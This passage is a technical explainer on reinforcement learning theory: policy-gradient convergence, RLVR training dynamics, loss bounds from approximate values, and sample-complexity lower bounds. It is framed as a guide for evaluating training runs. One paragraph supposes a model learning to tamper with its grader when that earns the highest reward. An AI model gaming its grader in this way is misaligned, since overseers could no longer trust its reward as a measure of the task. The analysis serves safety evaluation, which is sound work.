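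Faster methods can converge to a worse action. The natural policy gradient rescales each update to cancel the factor π(a) that causes the slow start. With exact gradients, this is much faster. The score difference in the two-action case grows by 1 per unit of time, so the better action's probability rises from one in a million to one half in about 14 units instead of 500,000. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the method gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states and actions.

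With sampled gradients, the same rescaling divides each reward by the probability of the action taken. Treat the corridor as a single choice between the bin (return 1) and the button, and start with equal probabilities and a step size of 1. If the robot happens to go to the bin first, the update adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the bin's score and raises its probability to 88%. A second trip raises it to 96% and a third to 98.5%. The chance that the robot goes to the bin every time, forever, is

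0.5 × 0.88 × 0.96 × 0.985 × … ≈ 0.41

Under plain softmax policy gradient, three trips to the bin raise its probability only to 87%. After t such trips in a row, the chance of trying the button next is about 1/(2t). This chance shrinks so slowly that the robot is certain to try the button eventually.

Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that this trade-off is general. If an algorithm samples only one suboptimal action, and the probability of choosing any other action shrinks faster than 1/t as a result, the algorithm has a positive chance of settling on the wrong policy. Plain softmax policy gradient shrinks this probability at exactly the 1/t limit. An algorithm can converge faster than 1/t and still be certain to reach the best policy if it has outside information about which action is best, but training doesn't normally provide this.

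A practical remedy is to train several robots and keep the one with the highest return. The chance that ten independently trained robots all go to the bin forever is about 1 in 7,000. Repeating the run may not be possible when training is very expensive.

### Training language models on right-or-wrong rewards

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, analyze the training of language models on right-or-wrong rewards (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For a single prompt, let J be the probability that the model answers correctly. The gradient of J is

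J(1 − J) · (g⁺ − g⁻)

where g⁺ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the model's correct answers more probable, and g⁻ is the same for its wrong answers. The factor J(1 − J) has the same value at a success rate of 0.1% as at 99.9%. Earlier analyses of this kind of training proved that the gradient becomes small, which is compatible with a model that almost never succeeds.

Suk and Duan bound J itself. An update of length η changes the log-odds of success, ln(J/(1−J)), by η times the update's alignment, plus an error of the order of η². The alignment is large when g⁺ − g⁻ is large and the update points along it. If each step is small enough relative to its alignment, then

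J ≥ J₀ / (J₀ + (1 − J₀) e^(−M/2))

where J₀ is the starting success rate and M is the running total of step length times alignment. From a success rate of 20%, a total of 12 guarantees 99%. From one in a million, a total of 37 does. But the total grows very slowly from a start like that, because the length of a REINFORCE step is proportional to J(1 − J).

The proof assumes that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly, and that the starting success rate is above zero. It does not show that M grows without limit. If M levels off and the steps shrink fast enough, the success rate stays strictly below 100%, so anyone applying the theorem has to measure the alignment. Suk and Duan estimated the alignment while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model, with GRPO on three sets of math problems. Accuracy rose with the estimated total much as the theory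 predicts.

Suk and Duan construct a case in which every update points in the right direction, yet a large constant step drives the success rate to zero. This can happen because there are many different wrong answers, and a long step can make some of them much more probable even as it moves the average in the right direction. The safe step length also shrinks as answers get longer. GRPO divides its updates by the length of the answer, which fits this result, but its steps shrink too slowly as the success rate approaches 100%. The ratio of its step length to the safe step length is about ten times as large at a 99% success rate as at 50%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may explain why training often levels off below 100%.

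Partial credit can also slow or stop training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies exact gradient flow on one prompt with a finite list of possible outputs. In its simulations, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, the policy moves toward it first, and the probability of the best output falls. The paper proves that this can make training take arbitrarily longer than it would with a reward that marks the mediocre output as bad. When outputs share parameters, so that making one more probable makes another less so, training may never reach the best output. The tabular theorems rule this out because every action in the tabular setting has its own score.

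Shang and colleagues found the same effect in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could teach it only the easier one, while a reward of 1 for following both and 0 otherwise could teach it both. When the reward on a single prompt is strictly right-or-wrong, training has no mediocre answer to stall on, but the slow start remains.

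### PPO and GRPO as developers run them

None of these theorems covers PPO or GRPO in full. Suk and Duan, for example, model GRPO as a single update per batch without clipping. Clipping keeps PPO and GRPO from changing the policy too much on one batch of samples. It stops rewarding further change once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

TRPO, the older method that PPO simplifies, limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much the whole distribution over actions has changed. The theory that each update improves the policy depends on this limit. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* that clipping the ratios does not enforce it. Once a token's ratio has passed 1.2, the clipped objective does not pull it back, and updates for other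 tokens can push it further because they all share one network. Enforcing the limit exactly would require summing over the entire vocabulary at every token, which takes too much computation for a large model.

The fast convergence rates proved for the natural policy gradient are weak support for PPO, even though PPO descends from that method. The proofs assume exact gradients, and with sampled gradients the natural policy gradient can converge to a suboptimal action. The 2021 paper by Mei and colleagues offers this as an explanation for why PPO and TRPO give very different results across random seeds. But it analyzes the natural policy gradient and doesn't show how PPO's clipping changes the result.

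Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, come closer to a positive result. They treat PPO and GRPO as approximations of an idealized method that chooses each new policy from all probability distributions over answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the problem no longer has the S-shaped curve that the scores introduced. They prove that a variant of GRPO converges to the optimum of the penalized objective at an exponential rate. The proof does not cover the parameters of a real network, which can only approximate each update. They acknowledge that the problem is generally far from convex in those parameters.

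The convergence argument gives reasonable grounds to expect high reward on tasks that the base model can sometimes do, because the worst failures need an unlucky start and pretraining usually provides a good one. If a base model solves a problem one time in ten, the two-action calculation gives 61 units of time to reach 99%, and the theory of right-or-wrong rewards describes steady progress as long as the updates stay aligned. The argument is much weaker for behavior that the base model almost never produces. If tampering with the grader would earn the highest reward but starts at a probability of one in a million, the optimum in the theorem includes the tampering, but a real training run may end long before its probability visibly rises.

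## Bound the loss from approximate values

A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others. When an agent acts on such a network's values, as DQN does, theorems rarely guarantee that those values become exactly right. The theorems that do apply bound how much return the agent loses when its values are wrong by a given amount.

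### From wrong values to lost return

The bound on lost return for a value table, 2γε/(1−γ), holds however the agent stores its values. Singh and Yee (1994) proved this in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* for any estimate V̂ within ε of the optimal value in every state, assuming the agent always takes the action with the highest r + γV̂(s′). Their proof considers the state with the largest loss, L.

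1. In that state the agent takes action b, although action a is optimal. It does so because r + γV̂(s′) is at least as high for b as for a.
2. Each of those two estimates is off by at most γε. Taking b and then acting optimally therefore costs at most 2γε.
3. The agent may keep making mistakes after b. From the next state on, it loses at most L, because L is the largest loss anywhere. Discounting reduces this to γL.
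4. So L is at most 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1−γ), and the bound is 2γε times that. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the highest possible value is 100 and the loss is at most 19.8. For an agent that stores Q-values, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ), because the error affects the comparison between actions directly instead of through the discounted value of the next state.

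A small error in the value estimate can cause a large loss if it occurs in the wrong place. Suppose the corridor robot's estimate is 0.16 too high at the start, 0.16 too low two steps to the right, and exact everywhere else. One step to the right of the start, going back left looks slightly better than going on (1.360 against 1.357). At the start, going right still looks better than going to the bin. The robot therefore steps back and forth between these two positions forever and earns nothing. It loses the full 1.35, whereas a robot that always goes to the bin loses only 0.35. The bound on the loss is 2.88.

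Slightly smaller errors would do no harm. In the corridor, the best action beats the other by at least 0.285 in every position. If every Q-value is within 0.14 of the truth, the ranking of the actions cannot change and the robot acts optimally, although the bound still allows a loss of 2.8. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) gives the general rule. The agent chooses correctly when the gap between two actions is much larger than the error, and loses little by choosing wrongly when the gap is much smaller. The harm comes from gaps about as large as the error. As an exception, the paper notes that updates can pass errors from state to state until even a clearly bad action looks good.

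Some algorithms, such as advantage learning, widen these gaps on purpose. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (Zhang, Gan and Tan, 2022) compared advantage learning with ordinary value iteration on a chain of 11 states. Advantage learning produced an average gap of 163, compared with 1.65 for value iteration, but it took 138 sweeps instead of 78 to find the optimal policy. In the early sweeps the wrong action looked best, and advantage learning widened the gap in that action's favor.

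An evaluator cannot measure ε directly, because nobody knows the optimal values of a large task, but can use the Bellman residual instead. This is the difference between a state's estimated value and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from the same estimates. If δ is the largest residual in any state, then ε is at most δ/(1−γ). The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) substitute this into the first bound to get 2γδ/(1−γ)². *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) also gives the bound 2δ/(1−γ), which is smaller whenever γ is above one half. For a residual of 0.1 at γ = 0.99, the two bounds are 1,980 and 20. Both require the largest residual over all states, which a sample of states can easily miss.

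### Errors that accumulate over sweeps

Singh and Yee's bound starts from values that are already close to optimal, and they note that it does not address how to get there. Approximate value iteration is the standard attempt. Each sweep computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for many states and then fits a network to the results, which adds an error of up to ε. If the largest error before a sweep is e, the largest error afterwards is at most γe + ε. Over many sweeps, this limit settles at ε/(1−γ). Putting that into the first bound gives a loss of at most

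2γε/(1−γ)²

in the long run. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis proved the same bound for approximate policy iteration in a 1996 book, where ε is the error in evaluating each policy. With ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Highest possible value | Bound if the final values are within 0.1 | Bound if each sweep adds an error of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
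| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.8 | 1,980 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 199.8 | 199,800 |

At γ = 0.99, the second bound limits the loss to 1,980, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 with this bound, every sweep would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 in every state.

The second bound cannot be improved in general. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that approximate value iteration can lose exactly this much. In its example, the states are numbered from 1 in a row. In every state except the first, the agent can move down one state without penalty or stay and incur a penalty. The optimal policy always moves, and every optimal value is 0. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 in state 2, 0.34 in state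 3, and rises toward 1.8 in higher-numbered states.

Training starts from the correct values. The first sweep's fitting error makes state 1 look 0.1 too low and state 2 look 0.1 too high. In state 2, moving now looks worth 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09, and staying looks worth −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.1, which is also −0.09. The agent may break the tie by staying, and staying forever loses 1.8. The second sweep carries both errors one state up and adds another 0.1 to each, which creates a tie in state 3, where staying forever loses 3.4. With each sweep the tie moves up to a state with a larger penalty, and the loss approaches 18, the value of the bound.

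Scherrer and Lesner also reduce this loss by keeping the policies from earlier sweeps and cycling through them, one per step. In the example, only the newest policy keeps the agent in the state with the tie. The previous policy moves the agent out, so it incurs the penalty once and loses at most 1.8 instead of 18. The general bound falls from 1,980 to about 31 when the agent cycles through the last 100 policies at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

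The argument for approximate methods is that errors seldom combine this badly in real tasks. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, reports that the second bound tends to be conservative in practice, though he calls it "far from reassuring" when γ is close to 1. He proves that the smaller bound 2γε/(1−γ) applies if approximate policy iteration converges to one policy. An evaluator with the training history can therefore check whether the agent's preferred actions stopped changing.

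### Bounds for average error

Another weakness of these bounds is that ε is the largest error in any state. Training a network minimizes an average error, usually the average squared error, over the states in the training data. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a few states.

Munos's 2007 paper replaces the largest error with the average one, at the price of an extra factor. In the simplest version, the average loss is at most

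2γCε/(1−γ)²

where ε is now the average absolute error over the training data. The factor C limits how many times more often any sequence of policies could visit a state than the training data include it, with later visits counting for less. If the training data cover every place that a policy could lead to, C is small.

The paper's example is a chain of N states with a reward of 1 at each end, where the agent fits a straight line to the values. After the first sweep, the targets are 1 at the two ends and 0 everywhere else. The line with the smallest worst-case error is flat at 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in every state. The line with the smallest average error is flat at 0, and its average error is 2/N. With 10,000 states and γ = 0.9, the bound from worst-case error is 90, although no value can exceed 10. In this chain C is at most about 18 for any N, so the bound from average error is 0.65.

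The gain disappears if some policy can take the agent from every state to a single state that is rare in the training data. With evenly spread data, C can then equal the number of states. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) relaxed the condition by showing that the loss depends on the average squared mismatch between two distributions of states rather than the maximum. Under either condition, a low training loss supports a claim of near-optimality only together with evidence that the training data cover the states where the agent ends up.

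### When approximation destroys convergence

All of these bounds assume that each sweep's fit stays close to its targets. If it doesn't, the values can grow without limit. Munos explains in *Finite-Time Bounds for Sampling-Based Fitted Dynamic Programming* that the convergence proof fails because the two steps control different errors. A Bellman update shrinks the largest error, and a least-squares fit never increases the average squared error, but doing one after the other may not shrink either.

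Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published an example with two states in 1996. State A leads to state B, state B leads back to itself, and there is no reward, so both true values are 0. The agent approximates these values with a single parameter w, setting V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w, so w = 0 gives the exact answer. Suppose γ is 0.9, w starts at 1, and each sweep gives both states equal weight in the fit.

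1. Both states lead to B, whose estimated value is 2, so the target for each is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
2. The fit chooses the new w so that w is near 1.8 and 2w is also near 1.8. Least squares gives w = (1.8 + 2 × 1.8)/5 = 1.08.
3. The next sweep starts from 1.08 and multiplies it by 1.08 again.

After 100 sweeps w is about 2,200. The target for B is below its current estimate and pushes w down, but the target for A is far above its estimate and pushes w up harder. Raising w to correct A also raises the estimate for B, which raises the next targets. As a result, w keeps growing for any γ above 5/6.

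Different data could prevent this divergence. If B appears more than twice as often as A, w shrinks toward 0. An agent that learns from its own steps in this environment sees A at most once and B from then on, so its estimates converge. Divergence here requires data that do not match the agent's own behavior. Researchers call the combination of function approximation, updates toward the agent's own estimates, and data from another policy the "deadly triad". The triad makes divergence possible but not inevitable. DQN has all three elements, with stored past play as its data from another policy, and it still learned many Atari games well.

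Restricting the approximation also helps. Some methods estimate each value as a weighted average of the targets, so no estimate can exceed the highest target, and the convergence proof holds again. A richer approximation can also help. In the two-state case, separate parameters for A and B would reduce the problem to a table. Munos's tutorial shows that fitted value iteration is sound in smooth environments if the network class grows with the number of samples.

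Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022), in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration*, analyze an algorithm closer to DQN. Its agent explores by occasionally acting at random, learns from a replay memory and fits a deep network. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per episode goes to zero if the optimal values are smooth and the network widens during training. For a two-layer network, a width that grows as the square root of the number of episodes is enough, whereas an earlier theory required the 13th power. The theorem does not cover DQN as developers run it, because the algorithm refits the network in every episode, while DQN takes one gradient step at a time on a network of fixed size.

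### Policies that never settle

Values can stay bounded while the policy keeps changing. Bertsekas shows this with another two-state problem, here with γ = 0.9. From state 2 the agent always returns to state 1. In state 1 it can try to stay, which succeeds 90% of the time and earns 1 when it does, or leave for state 2 and earn nothing. Trying to stay is optimal. The approximation again has the form V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w.

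Suppose the agent evaluates the optimal policy by fitting w to the states that this policy visits. The standard fitting method, which Bertsekas calls the projected equation, gives w ≈ 3.9, so state 2 looks worth 7.8. Leaving now looks worth 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.0, and trying to stay looks worth only 4.8, so the agent switches to leaving. That policy never earns a reward, so evaluating it gives w = 0. With both values at 0, trying to stay looks better again, because it is the only action with an immediate reward. The agent keeps alternating between the best policy and the worst, so its final policy depends on when training stops.

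Bertsekas argues that such cycles explain why approximate policy iteration did poorly at Tetris. With a standard set of 22 board features, it reached average scores of a few thousand, while random search over the weights of the same features reached 600,000 to 900,000. The approximation could therefore represent a far better policy than training produced. Cycling may not be the whole explanation, since a policy-gradient method, which doesn't switch abruptly between greedy policies, also scored only a few thousand with those features.

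Policies change even faster with deep networks. In agents like DQN, a handful of updates can change the highest-valued action in a large fraction of states, which Tom Schaul and colleagues named "policy churn" in 2022. They suggested that churn might help as an accidental form of exploration. Hongyao Tang and Glen Berseth later found that churn in the values and in the policy amplify each other, and that penalizing both improved several algorithms. Churn makes the third link of the argument harder to check. If the policy never settles, there may be no limit for the trained agent to be close to, and two checkpoints from the same run may behave differently in many states while earning similar returns.

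### What a small gap guarantees

An evaluator can seldom measure errors in values, but can often estimate the agent's average return. The performance difference lemma, which Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, credits to Sham Kakade and John Langford, connects the return to individual actions. It holds for any policy, including a language model trained with PPO or GRPO. For a policy π that starts in state s₀,

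V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[ V*(s) − Q*(s,a) ]

The left side is the suboptimality gap. The term V*(s) − Q*(s,a) is the return lost by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The expectation E averages over the states and actions that π visits, weighting step t by (1−γ)γ^t.

The proof starts from the loss due to the action at step t, which on average is V*(s_t) minus the reward minus γV*(s_{t+1}). Multiplying each loss by γ^t and summing over an episode cancels every V* after the first, which leaves V*(s₀) minus the return.

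The corridor robot that steps back and forth illustrates the sum. Going right from the start loses nothing. Going back left from the next position loses 0.285, and the robot does this on its second, fourth and sixth steps, and so on. With discounting, these losses add up to 0.285 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 1.35, which is the robot's total loss of return.

A small gap does limit how often a policy makes large mistakes. An action's loss is never negative, so losses cannot cancel out. Mistakes with a loss of at least c therefore happen on average at most gap/c times per episode, with later mistakes counting for less. If the gap is 0.5, mistakes with a loss of 10 or more happen on average at most once in 20 episodes by this count.

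The limit is very weak for rare situations. Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some situation arises in one episode out of 10,000. No value exceeds 100, so the agent can lose at most 100 there. The situation therefore adds at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the gap, and less if it arises late in an episode. An agent that behaves as badly as possible in that situation can have almost the same return as one that behaves perfectly.

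Testing for average return would hardly reveal the difference. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, measuring the average with a standard error of 0.01 takes a million test episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of missing the situation. Situations that the policy itself never reaches add nothing to the gap. A corridor robot that goes to the bin from the start never visits the other 19 positions, so 2¹⁹ (524,288) policies share its return of exactly 1.

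If the agent is released into a new setting where the rare situation arises in one episode out of ten, the same arithmetic gives a possible loss of 10, up from 0.01. Munos's factor C measures this kind of mismatch, which the average return in training does not reveal.

A policy can also have near-optimal return and never finish the task. Singh and Yee point out that if the only objective is to reach a goal and the discount factor is low, the difference in value between reaching it and never reaching it may be tiny. In a corridor without the bin, at γ = 0.5, pressing the button is worth 0.00002 from the start, so a robot that never presses it is within that amount of optimal.

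Worst-case bounds on the values would cover rare situations, since ε limits the error in every state. But a small ε is hardest to achieve in the states that training seldom visits, because training gives them little weight. An agent that acts sensibly in common situations may well act sensibly in similar rare ones, but that depends on how its network generalizes, and near-optimal return is hardly evidence about that. The lemma leaves open how the agent behaves in rare situations, including those where the reward doesn't match the task, and that behavior matters when judging the agent's goals.

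## Estimate how much experience optimality would take

Earlier sections described algorithms that converge extremely slowly, but a better algorithm might be faster in each case. A lower bound gives the minimum experience that even the best algorithm would need. Comparing that bound with the length of a training run is a quick way to test the third link, that the run went far enough.

A lower bound applies to a class of environments, such as all those with a million states and four actions. It means that every algorithm needs at least a certain amount of experience in at least one environment in the class. The bound has to cover a class because, for any single environment, some algorithm needs no experience. For example, an algorithm that always outputs "go right" solves the corridor immediately, but it fails if the designers swap the bin and the button. The hard environment may differ from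 one algorithm to another, and most environments in the class may be easy.

Researchers count experience in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of steps an algorithm needs to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose suboptimality gap is at most ε. Regret is the total return the algorithm loses while learning, compared with following the optimal policy from the start. A corridor robot that goes to the bin in every episode loses 0.35 each time, so its regret after 1,000 episodes is about 350.

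### Samples needed to fill a table

The simplest setting gives the learner a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For this setting, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave upper and lower bounds of the same order,

SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

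where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The upper bound is for the method, mentioned earlier, of estimating the environment's probabilities and then planning, here with equally many samples of every pair.

Their lower bound is for estimating the optimal Q-values, but an agent can act well without accurate values. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that the same formula holds for finding a good policy if the learner decides in advance how often to sample each state-action pair. They also report gaps in the lower-bound proof in the 2013 journal version of Azar's work. For learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones, they cite a 2020 lower bound that differs only in having 1/δ instead of SA/δ inside the logarithm.

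Take a million states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the highest possible value. Leaving out the logarithm and the constants, the formula gives

4,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 4 × 10¹² samples.

The constants matter a great deal. With a failure probability of 5%, the theorems of Zurek and Chen imply that 10¹⁷ samples are enough for any environment of this size, and that some need at least about 10⁹. At a million samples a second, 10⁹ take 17 minutes, 4 × 10¹² take 46 days and 10¹⁷ take more than 3,000 years. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the exact number of samples needed, but it does show how that number grows. Doubling the number of states doubles the samples needed, and halving ε quadruples them.

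By the same formula, a run of 50 million steps would cover 50 state-action pairs at this accuracy, ignoring constant factors. Any agent that plays a video game well after 50 million steps has relied on something the formula doesn't include, such as similarity between states or a lack of randomness.

### Why rare events make learning slow

In the hard environments that Azar and colleagues use in their proof, each action in each starting state leads to a separate state that acts like a machine, paying 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the learner has to distinguish a machine that breaks with a probability of 0.337% per step from one that breaks with a probability of 0.300%. Their values are about 74.3 and 76.3, slightly more than 2 apart, so no single estimate is within 1 of both.

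In 25,000 steps, the first machine would break about 84 times and the second about 75 times, if each is restarted after every breakdown. These counts typically vary by about 9 through chance alone, so the difference only begins to show after 25,000 steps. The learner cannot use what it learns about one machine to judge another, so four million machines would take at least 10¹¹ steps.

The same example explains the third power of 1−γ. If γ rises to 0.999 and ε stays at 1, the relevant breakdowns become 10 times rarer and the difference between the two machines becomes 100 times smaller. The number of steps needed is proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the difference. The variance falls by a factor of 10 and the squared difference by a factor of 10,000, so learning takes 1,000 times as long.

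### Regret without a simulator

A real agent usually has to walk to a state before it can learn about it. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard this is by the diameter D, the average number of steps that the best policy needs to get between the two states that are furthest apart. For undiscounted tasks, they prove that any algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

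√(DSAT)

after T steps in some environment. Their own algorithm guarantees a regret of order DS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors.

Dividing the lower bound by T gives the average loss per step, √(DSA/T). Reducing this to a small number η takes about DSA/η² steps. If D equals the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and a loss of ε in discounted return counts as (1−γ)ε per step, this becomes SA/((1−γ)³ε²), the same count as before.

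The earlier conference version, by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, sketches the proof with an environment of many linked pairs of states. In each pair, one state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. Every action has the same small chance of moving the agent from one to the other, except that one action in one pair has a slightly better chance of leading to the rewarding state. The proof sets the size of this advantage so that T steps are barely enough to find it. An agent would find a larger advantage sooner, and would lose less reward by missing a smaller one.

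For tasks with episodes of H steps, *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives a lower bound of √(H²SAT), where T is again the total number of steps. The paper proves that, over long runs, Q-learning comes within a factor of √H of this bound if it adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. Belomestny and colleagues report that several recent algorithms match the lower bound. Agents that explore by occasionally acting at random don't have these guarantees and can take exponentially longer in bad cases.

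Learning takes more episodes if the environment's rules change from step to step within an episode. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that finding a near-optimal policy can then take on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, compared with H²SA/ε² under fixed rules. In their example, the agent may wait in the starting state, then walks down a tree of choices and takes a final action that wins about half the time. One combination of waiting time, branch and final action wins slightly more often. The learner must test each branch at every possible time, which accounts for the extra factor of H.

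### One hidden sequence

Learning can also be slow when nothing is random. Suppose that an environment pays a reward only if the agent takes exactly the right action at each of T steps, like a combination lock, and gives no sign of progress along the way. There are A^T possible sequences, and each failed attempt rules out one of them. An algorithm must therefore try about half of them for an even chance of success. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that this is the worst case for deterministic environments. Some algorithm solves every such environment with at most about

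T × A^T / 2

steps, and no algorithm can do better on all of them. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is about 10¹³ steps, or four months at a million steps a second. With 30 steps it is 1.7 × 10¹⁹, or about 550,000 years.

If the environment gave a small reward for each correct step, the agent could find the sequence one action at a time, in at most 80 attempts for the 20-step lock.

More training brings an agent closer to the optimum, but it helps much less with locks than with ordinary noise. Four times as much experience halves the error from noise, but lengthens the longest lock an algorithm can open by only about one step. If part of the optimum is behind a long lock, no realistic amount of training reaches it without hints or prior knowledge.

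The corridor shows how loose the general formulas can be. Dividing its rewards by 10 puts them between 0 and 1 and makes the gap between bin and button 0.035. With 20 positions, 2 actions and γ = 0.9, the formula for a table gives 33 million samples, and the formula for locks gives 10 million steps. But nothing in the corridor is random, and for deterministic environments Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound of S × A × T for an algorithm that deliberately seeks out untried actions. That is 800 steps for a 20-step episode.

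### Whether known features help

A table treats every state as unrelated to the others, while neural networks are useful because they generalize across states. Theorists have mostly studied generalization with linear functions. Each state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its features, and its value is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Without noise, linear regression needs only d examples to find the d weights. If reinforcement learning scaled the same way, an agent with 100 good features would need experience in proportion to 100, however many states there are.

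Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that learning can take a number of samples exponential in the length of the episode, even when the learner has a simulator and the optimal policy picks the action with the highest linear score, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) lists a companion result for optimal values that are linear up to a small error.

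The lock explains how this can happen:

1. Give each of the 10¹² sequences of the 20-step lock its own direction in a space with d dimensions. In high dimensions there is room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. About 11,000 dimensions are enough to keep the overlap between any two of the 10¹² directions below 0.1.
2. Use the direction of the correct sequence as the weights. The weighted sum is then 1 for the correct sequence and within 0.1 of 0 for all the others, which is almost exactly the true value. Separate weights for each step do the same for partial sequences.
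3. The learner knows all the features, but the correct weights could be any of the 10¹² directions. A failed attempt still rules out only one of them.

Good weights therefore exist, and an agent that had them would act optimally, but finding them is as hard as opening the lock.

Gellért Weisz and colleagues proved in 2021 that an exponential lower bound on the experience needed still holds when the optimal values are exactly linear. Their proof uses environments where the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of features. Yuanhao Wang and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound the same year for agents without a simulator, even when the best action is better than every other by a fixed margin. *Going Beyond Linear RL* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar result for neural networks, for the case where a network can approximate the value function and the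 optimal policy has a simple form.

### When the data suffice but the computation does not

Sometimes a modest amount of experience is enough to determine a good policy, but computing that policy would take too long. Daniel Kane and colleagues studied problems with deterministic transitions, a few actions, and optimal V and Q functions that are both linear in known features. The number of samples needed for these problems is polynomial in the number of features, but Kane and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time unless NP = RP. That would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* proves a similar hardness result when the values of every policy in a chosen set are linear.

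These results matter for the convergence argument because training runs have limited computation as well as limited data. An agent may have enough data to identify the optimal policy but too little computation to get close to it.

### Structure that makes learning efficient

Learning becomes efficient under stronger assumptions about the environment. The best-studied is linear Bellman completeness, which requires that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any value estimate that is linear in the features gives another linear function of the features. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) explains that this is enough for learning from few samples if the data come from wide enough exploration.

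The two-state example of diverging values from the previous section lacks this property. Its estimates have the form (w, 2w), but applying the Bellman equation to (1, 2) gives (1.8, 1.8), which does not have that form. Adding features can destroy completeness. With no features, the only possible estimate is (0, 0), and the Bellman equation leaves it unchanged. Adding the feature (1, 2) breaks the property, and only a second feature restores it. A larger network therefore doesn't necessarily come closer to satisfying the assumption.

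Computationally efficient algorithms under completeness have taken longer to find. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) lists the cases that have them: easy exploration, deterministic transitions, and a constant number of actions. It adds an efficient algorithm for deterministic environments under a different assumption, that the values of every policy are linear.

A still stronger assumption is the linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities and rewards are themselves linear in d known features. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, give an algorithm that runs efficiently and needs of the order of

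(d³/(1−γ)³ + d · log A/(1−γ)^3.5) / ε²

samples. The number of states doesn't appear. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, with 4 actions and 100 features, this is about 10¹² samples, whether there are a million states or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Roughly, d³ takes the place of SA, so for a million states and 4 actions the features improve on the guarantee for a table only if there are fewer than about 160 of them.

Huang and colleagues study values that a two-layer neural network can represent exactly. When transitions are deterministic and a simulator is available, their algorithm works backward from the last step. It learns the last step's values, acts optimally on them, and uses the resulting returns as exact values for the step before. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of features but exponential in the width of the network. When transitions are random, errors can grow from step to step, so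 Huang and colleagues assume completeness or a sufficient margin between the best action and the others. Such a margin makes learning efficient with a simulator, but Wang's result shows that it can be useless to an agent that has to explore on its own.

### Comparing the bounds with a training run

An evaluator can make a rough comparison in four steps:

1. Count the state-action pairs and compute SA/((1−γ)³ε²), with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1 and ε set to the gap that matters for the judgment.
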